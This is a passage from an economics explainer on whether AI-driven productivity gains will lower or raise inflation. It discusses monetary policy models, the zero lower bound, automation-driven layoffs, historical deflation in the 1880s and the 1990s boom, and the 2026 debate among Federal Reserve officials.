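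Later work concentrates on the wait for the gains. St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) describes a model in which people learn that productivity will be substantially higher a year from now. Households spend part of the expected income immediately and firms invest a little more. Output and inflation rise although the economy can't yet produce any more than before. There are three versions of what follows:

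- The central bank raises its rate early and the gains arrive on time. Inflation returns towards 2% and the bank can cut again.
- The gains arrive, but the bank has kept its rate constant. Inflation rises further at the start and stays above target, because the productivity gains have also raised the neutral rate.
- The gains never arrive. Growth drops sharply, but inflation stays high because the extra spending has already pushed prices up.

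None of the three ends in deflation. However, the news in this model covers only the year ahead, and the productivity gains do not depend on interest rates. If higher rates slowed AI adoption, raising them early would also delay the relief from those gains.

Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2025), in *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?*, found a similar delay in historical data. After good news about technology, productivity hardly changed at first and then rose gradually, while the main measures of economic activity responded sooner because people felt richer. The data cover earlier innovations, and AI could spread faster or slower.

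Abo-Zaid (2026) estimates that AI added at least 0.2 percentage points a year to American inflation between 2007 and 2025, using an index of AI activity that combines patents, investment, capital and data centres. Generative AI products barely existed for most of that period, so the estimate must largely reflect older forms of AI, or other things that grew at the same time as the index. It is weak evidence about AI's future effect on inflation, but it does not support the idea that AI has been holding inflation down.

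### When interest rates reach zero

A central bank can fail to stop deflation if it runs out of room to cut. Spending depends mainly on the real interest rate, which is the policy rate minus expected inflation. In a severe slump, the economy might need a real rate of −2%. With the policy rate at zero, the central bank can provide that only if people expect 2% inflation:

| Expected inflation | Real interest rate when the policy rate is zero |
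|---|---|
| 2.0% | −2.0% |
| 0.4% | −0.4% |
| −1.5% | +1.5% |

If people expect prices to fall by 1.5% a year, the real interest rate is 3.5 percentage points too high. They spend less, wages grow more slowly, and prices fall faster, which raises the real rate again. Low inflation is therefore risky even if better technology caused it, because it leaves less room to cut interest rates in the next slump.

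The Fed's policy rate was 3.5% to 3.75% in early 2026, according to a Financial Times report quoted in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The rate has risen by a quarter of a point since the summer, and inflation is well above target, so the zero limit is not an immediate problem. A lasting AI boom would raise the neutral rate, which would keep the policy rate further from zero.

AI could also lower the neutral rate, a possibility Musalem mentions in a footnote. If machines replace workers, more income goes to the owners of capital, who tend to save more of it, and the extra saving pushes interest rates down. Goods would then get cheaper while the central bank had less room to cut rates to support spending. This combination is the most plausible route from AI to lasting deflation.

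When the policy rate is at zero, central banks can still buy bonds to lower long-term interest rates, or promise to keep the policy rate low for years. Governments can also send people money or spend more themselves. Warsh has long been uncomfortable with promises about future rates, but he calls the Fed's use of them in the 2008 financial crisis essential. He accepts unconventional measures in genuine crises and wants the Fed to use them sparingly otherwise.

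### Could job losses cut spending?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate even though all of them would be better off holding back. Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers. One replaces a worker on $50,000 with AI that costs $30,000, which saves it $20,000. The worker used to spend the whole $50,000 equally across the ten firms, so each firm loses $5,000 in sales. The firm that automated is still $15,000 ahead. But if all ten do the same, each saves $20,000 and loses $50,000 in sales.

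A firm that held back from automating on its own would still lose the sales and would miss the saving on labor. In the model's simplest version, where every task is equally easy to automate, firms replace their entire workforce. An agreement to stop would not hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Firms with too few customers would then presumably compete by cutting prices, causing the harmful kind of deflation.

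The ten-firm example works only if nobody spends the $20,000 saving or the $30,000 paid for AI. The basic version of the model makes a similar assumption, that firm owners spend nothing on the products. But owners do buy things, and AI companies spend heavily on chips, buildings and power. Total spending falls only if the people who gain income spend less of it than the people who lost it would have. That could happen, because rich households save more of their income, but so far the investment boom has pushed total spending up.

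The central bank could also respond to lost spending by cutting interest rates. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, doubts that this would always help. She argued in February that in a productivity boom, higher unemployment "may not indicate increased slack" (Curran 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*). Slack means idle workers and equipment that more spending could put back to work. If AI replaces 100 translators while builders are short of electricians, lower rates mostly raise electricians' pay, and the translators stay unemployed until they retrain.

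Aldasoro and colleagues conclude instead that the same mismatch strengthens AI's disinflationary effect, because the longer displaced workers take to find jobs, the less they consume. The two arguments are compatible, because unemployed translators spend less, but whether the economy has slack depends on whether other people's spending has replaced theirs.

In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Michael Barr (2026), another Fed governor, describes three scenarios: gradual adoption, a "jobless boom" and a stall. In the jobless boom, AI agents replace many professional and service workers, layoffs soar, and a large share of the population becomes practically unemployable. The layoff trap would matter most in this scenario, and Barr says society would have to rethink the social safety net. Payments to people without work would also keep up demand,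 so they could prevent deflation as well as hardship.

In February, Barr thought the research best fitted gradual adoption of AI. In September, Cook still saw limited evidence of widespread job disruption, according to *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026).

A stall could be deflationary too. Barr cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If the expected customers don't appear, companies may default, lenders may lose money, and construction of data centres may stop. The St. Louis Fed model predicts high inflation when AI falls short of expectations, but a wave of defaults could cut spending by much more than the loss of optimism in that model. Lenzu warns that AI could be costly to adopt and raise prices while overvalued shares and heavy borrowing make the financial system fragile. Cutting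 interest rates would then worsen inflation, while raising them could set off a crash.

### Which prices should a central bank hold steady?

When one group of prices keeps falling relative to another, a central bank can't keep both stable. Kosuke Aoki's *Optimal monetary policy responses to relative-price changes* (2001) models an economy where some firms change prices immediately and others only occasionally. In that model, the central bank should stabilise the prices that change slowly and let the flexible ones move.

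The reason is that slow-adjusting prices don't keep up when costs change. Take two equally good barbers who both charge $30. If wages rise by 10% and only one of them updates his price this year, he charges $33 while the other still charges $30. Customers crowd into the cheaper shop, although it is no more efficient. If barbers' costs are steady, neither needs to change his price and the problem doesn't arise. Memory chip prices adjust quickly, so changes in chip costs cause much less of this waste.

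Alexander Wolman's *The Optimal Rate of Inflation with Trending Relative Prices* (2011) applies similar reasoning to relative prices that drift apart for decades. If service prices adjust more slowly than goods prices, this argument favours keeping service prices nearly flat and letting goods get cheaper, which means mild deflation overall. In the CPI, the gap between goods and services inflation was 1.6 points a year between 2000 and 2019. With that gap and a basket of 40% goods and 60% services, flat service prices would mean inflation of about −0.6%. In the AI example, they would mean −3%, as in the last row of the first table.

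The theory is a good argument against fighting every fall in goods prices, but it gives only weak support for aiming at deflation. Wages are slow to adjust as well, and employers rarely cut them. If average pay grew by only 0.5% a year, many workers would need a pay cut for others to get a rise. Deflation of 3% would also make debts harder to repay and leave a central bank's interest rates close to the zero limit.

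The Fed currently aims for 2% inflation on the PCE price index, which Warsh called "a firm, fixed target" at Jackson Hole. If AI makes some prices fall and the Fed meets that target, other prices must rise by more than 2% on average.

### The falling prices of the 1880s and the boom of the 1990s

General deflation has accompanied technological change before. Martha Gimbel, who heads the Budget Lab at Yale, told Axios that the Industrial Revolution led to the Great Deflation of the 1870s. Prices in the United States then fell for roughly two decades, by about 1% to 2% a year, while railways and new machinery made farms and factories more productive and output grew quickly.

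The money system was very different then. The United States tied the dollar to gold from 1879 and had no central bank. The supply of gold grew slowly, so spending could not keep pace with the growing output of goods. Under such a system, even ordinary technological progress can cause deflation. In the two-speed economy before AI, prices would fall 1.4% a year if wages grew only 0.5% a year. When gold discoveries and better extraction methods increased the gold supply in the 1890s, the long fall in prices ended, although technology kept improving.

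The experience also shows that falling prices, even when they reflect progress, hurt borrowers whose own output hasn't risen. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for $1 a bushel owed the equivalent of 1,000 bushels. If the price fell to 70 cents, he owed the equivalent of 1,429. A farmer whose new machinery had raised his harvest by 43% could repay the debt as easily as before, but a neighbour with old equipment had to give up a larger share of his harvest.

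Barr also notes that several prominent railways went bankrupt in the early 1890s, which weakened the banks that had lent to them. He says this made the economy more vulnerable, though he does not think it triggered the Panic of 1893, a severe banking crisis. AI companies' growing debts make this a more worrying parallel than the slow fall in prices.

The late 1990s are a closer comparison, because the Fed could set interest rates freely and computers were raising productivity. Underlying CPI inflation fell from around 3% to around 2%. According to Musalem, the Fed under Alan Greenspan recognised the productivity boom and did not raise rates even though the economy seemed to be growing unsustainably fast. But the boom did not lead it to cut rates either. It kept the policy rate above 5%, more than 3 points above inflation. It cut rates in 1998 in response to financial crises in Asia, Russia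 and Brazil and the collapse of a large hedge fund, then started raising them again less than a year later.

Even the fall of one percentage point was only partly due to computers. Musalem lists other causes, including smaller government deficits, lower military spending after the Cold War, growing trade and a recession in Asia that made commodities cheap. Most of these forces are now absent or reversed. In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking*, New York Fed president Williams (2026) says that so much else happened during earlier changes in productivity growth that it is hard to isolate the effect of productivity on inflation.

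If AI lowered inflation by a full percentage point, core PCE inflation would fall from 3.3%, its July 2026 rate, to 2.3%. That would still be above the Federal Reserve's 2% target and far from deflation.

### The argument inside the Federal Reserve

Before he became Fed chairman in May 2026, Warsh argued that AI would bring "the most productivity enhancing wave of our lifetimes", expanding output and allowing the Fed to cut rates. Academic economists in a Financial Times poll rejected the claim that an AI boom would make room for cuts. Warsh's argument has some support in theory, since the central bank in the BIS model cuts rates at first when AI's gains come as a surprise. The 1990s also suggest that a central bank can do harm by assuming that fast growth must cause inflation. But his argument is weak on timing, because people have been anticipating AI's gains and spending on them in advance.

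Jefferson was fairly optimistic in February. Output per hour in American business had grown 2.2% a year since the start of 2020, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, and he thought strong productivity growth might help bring inflation down. He also warned that AI investment could temporarily raise inflation unless the Fed offset it. In his view, whether higher productivity lowers inflation depends partly on whether the Fed keeps demand in line with supply. Barr was more cautious and wanted to hold rates steady for some time and see goods inflation retreat before considering another cut.

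Musalem objected in May to cutting rates in anticipation of productivity gains from AI. St. Louis Fed staff estimated a 25% probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth. If the Fed waits and AI then lowers inflation, it can cut rates later. If it cuts first and the gains don't come, inflation stays high and people may stop believing in the Fed's inflation target. Musalem compares this risk with the 1970s, when the Fed overestimated productivity growth and later needed very high interest rates and a severe recession to bring inflation down.

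The figures from Jefferson and the St. Louis Fed conflict less than they seem to. Output per hour rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, as they have been doing. Total factor productivity, which excludes that effect, has grown by only 1.11% a year since ChatGPT's release, slightly below its historical average. AI might still be raising productivity, but the aggregate statistics don't clearly show it.

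In the September speech that Irwin reports, Cook attributed part of the surge in chip, computer and software prices to a shift in spending that should ease as supply catches up. She said that using interest rates to fight it could be a mistake because "addressing relative price shifts is not our role". Aoki makes a similar argument. Cook worried more about the AI build-out raising costs in the rest of the economy.

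Cook expects AI to bring modest disinflation within a few years, but too late to offset the pressure in 2026. In a World Economic Forum survey that Axios reported in June, economists likewise expected most sectors to wait another two years for notable productivity gains. By October 1, Cook was calling AI's effect on inflation one of her main concerns for 2027, Saphir reported for Reuters. Central banks usually ignore temporary supply problems, but Cook said recent ones had lasted surprisingly long and the best response might now be different.

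In September 2026 the Fed voted unanimously to raise its policy rate by a quarter of a point, its first increase since 2023. PCE inflation had been 3.4% in August and had exceeded the Fed's target for more than five and a half years. The Iran war's effect on energy prices accounted for a large part of the inflation problem, so the decision reflected more than AI's effect on prices. Still, the Fed raised rates during the boom that Warsh had expected to make room for cuts.

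Warsh has become more cautious about how and when AI's benefits will arrive. In Jackson Hole he asked, without answering, whether and when AI would cause a sustained rise in productivity. He also asked whether the gains would go to the owners of AI models, chips and power plants or eventually reach other businesses and consumers. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) quotes him in October as saying that AI was "obviously hitting the demand side of the economy" before the supply side, though he still expected it to create wealth in the end.

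In November, Fed chairman Warsh spoke about faster growth, job losses and the risk of a steep fall in share prices, but not about inflation, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026). Many of his colleagues blame data centres for faster price increases. After inflation rose again in October, many of them signalled support for further rate rises, including one at the December meeting.

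Warsh has asked a task force on productivity and jobs to recommend by the end of 2026 how the Fed should deal with AI. Some of his five task forces may miss that deadline. The members of this one are Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave working for Anthropic. All three have ties to companies that profit from AI. Warsh says the recommendations will not affect current interest rate decisions.

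Andreessen's preview of his contribution gives little support to the original case for rate cuts. At the November conference that Brown reported on, Andreessen repeated his argument about regulation and predicted that AI would disappoint both "utopians and the doomers", since productivity and the economy as a whole might hardly grow any faster. If he is right, AI would cause less disinflation than Warsh once expected, and the Fed would have little reason to raise or lower its estimate of the neutral rate.
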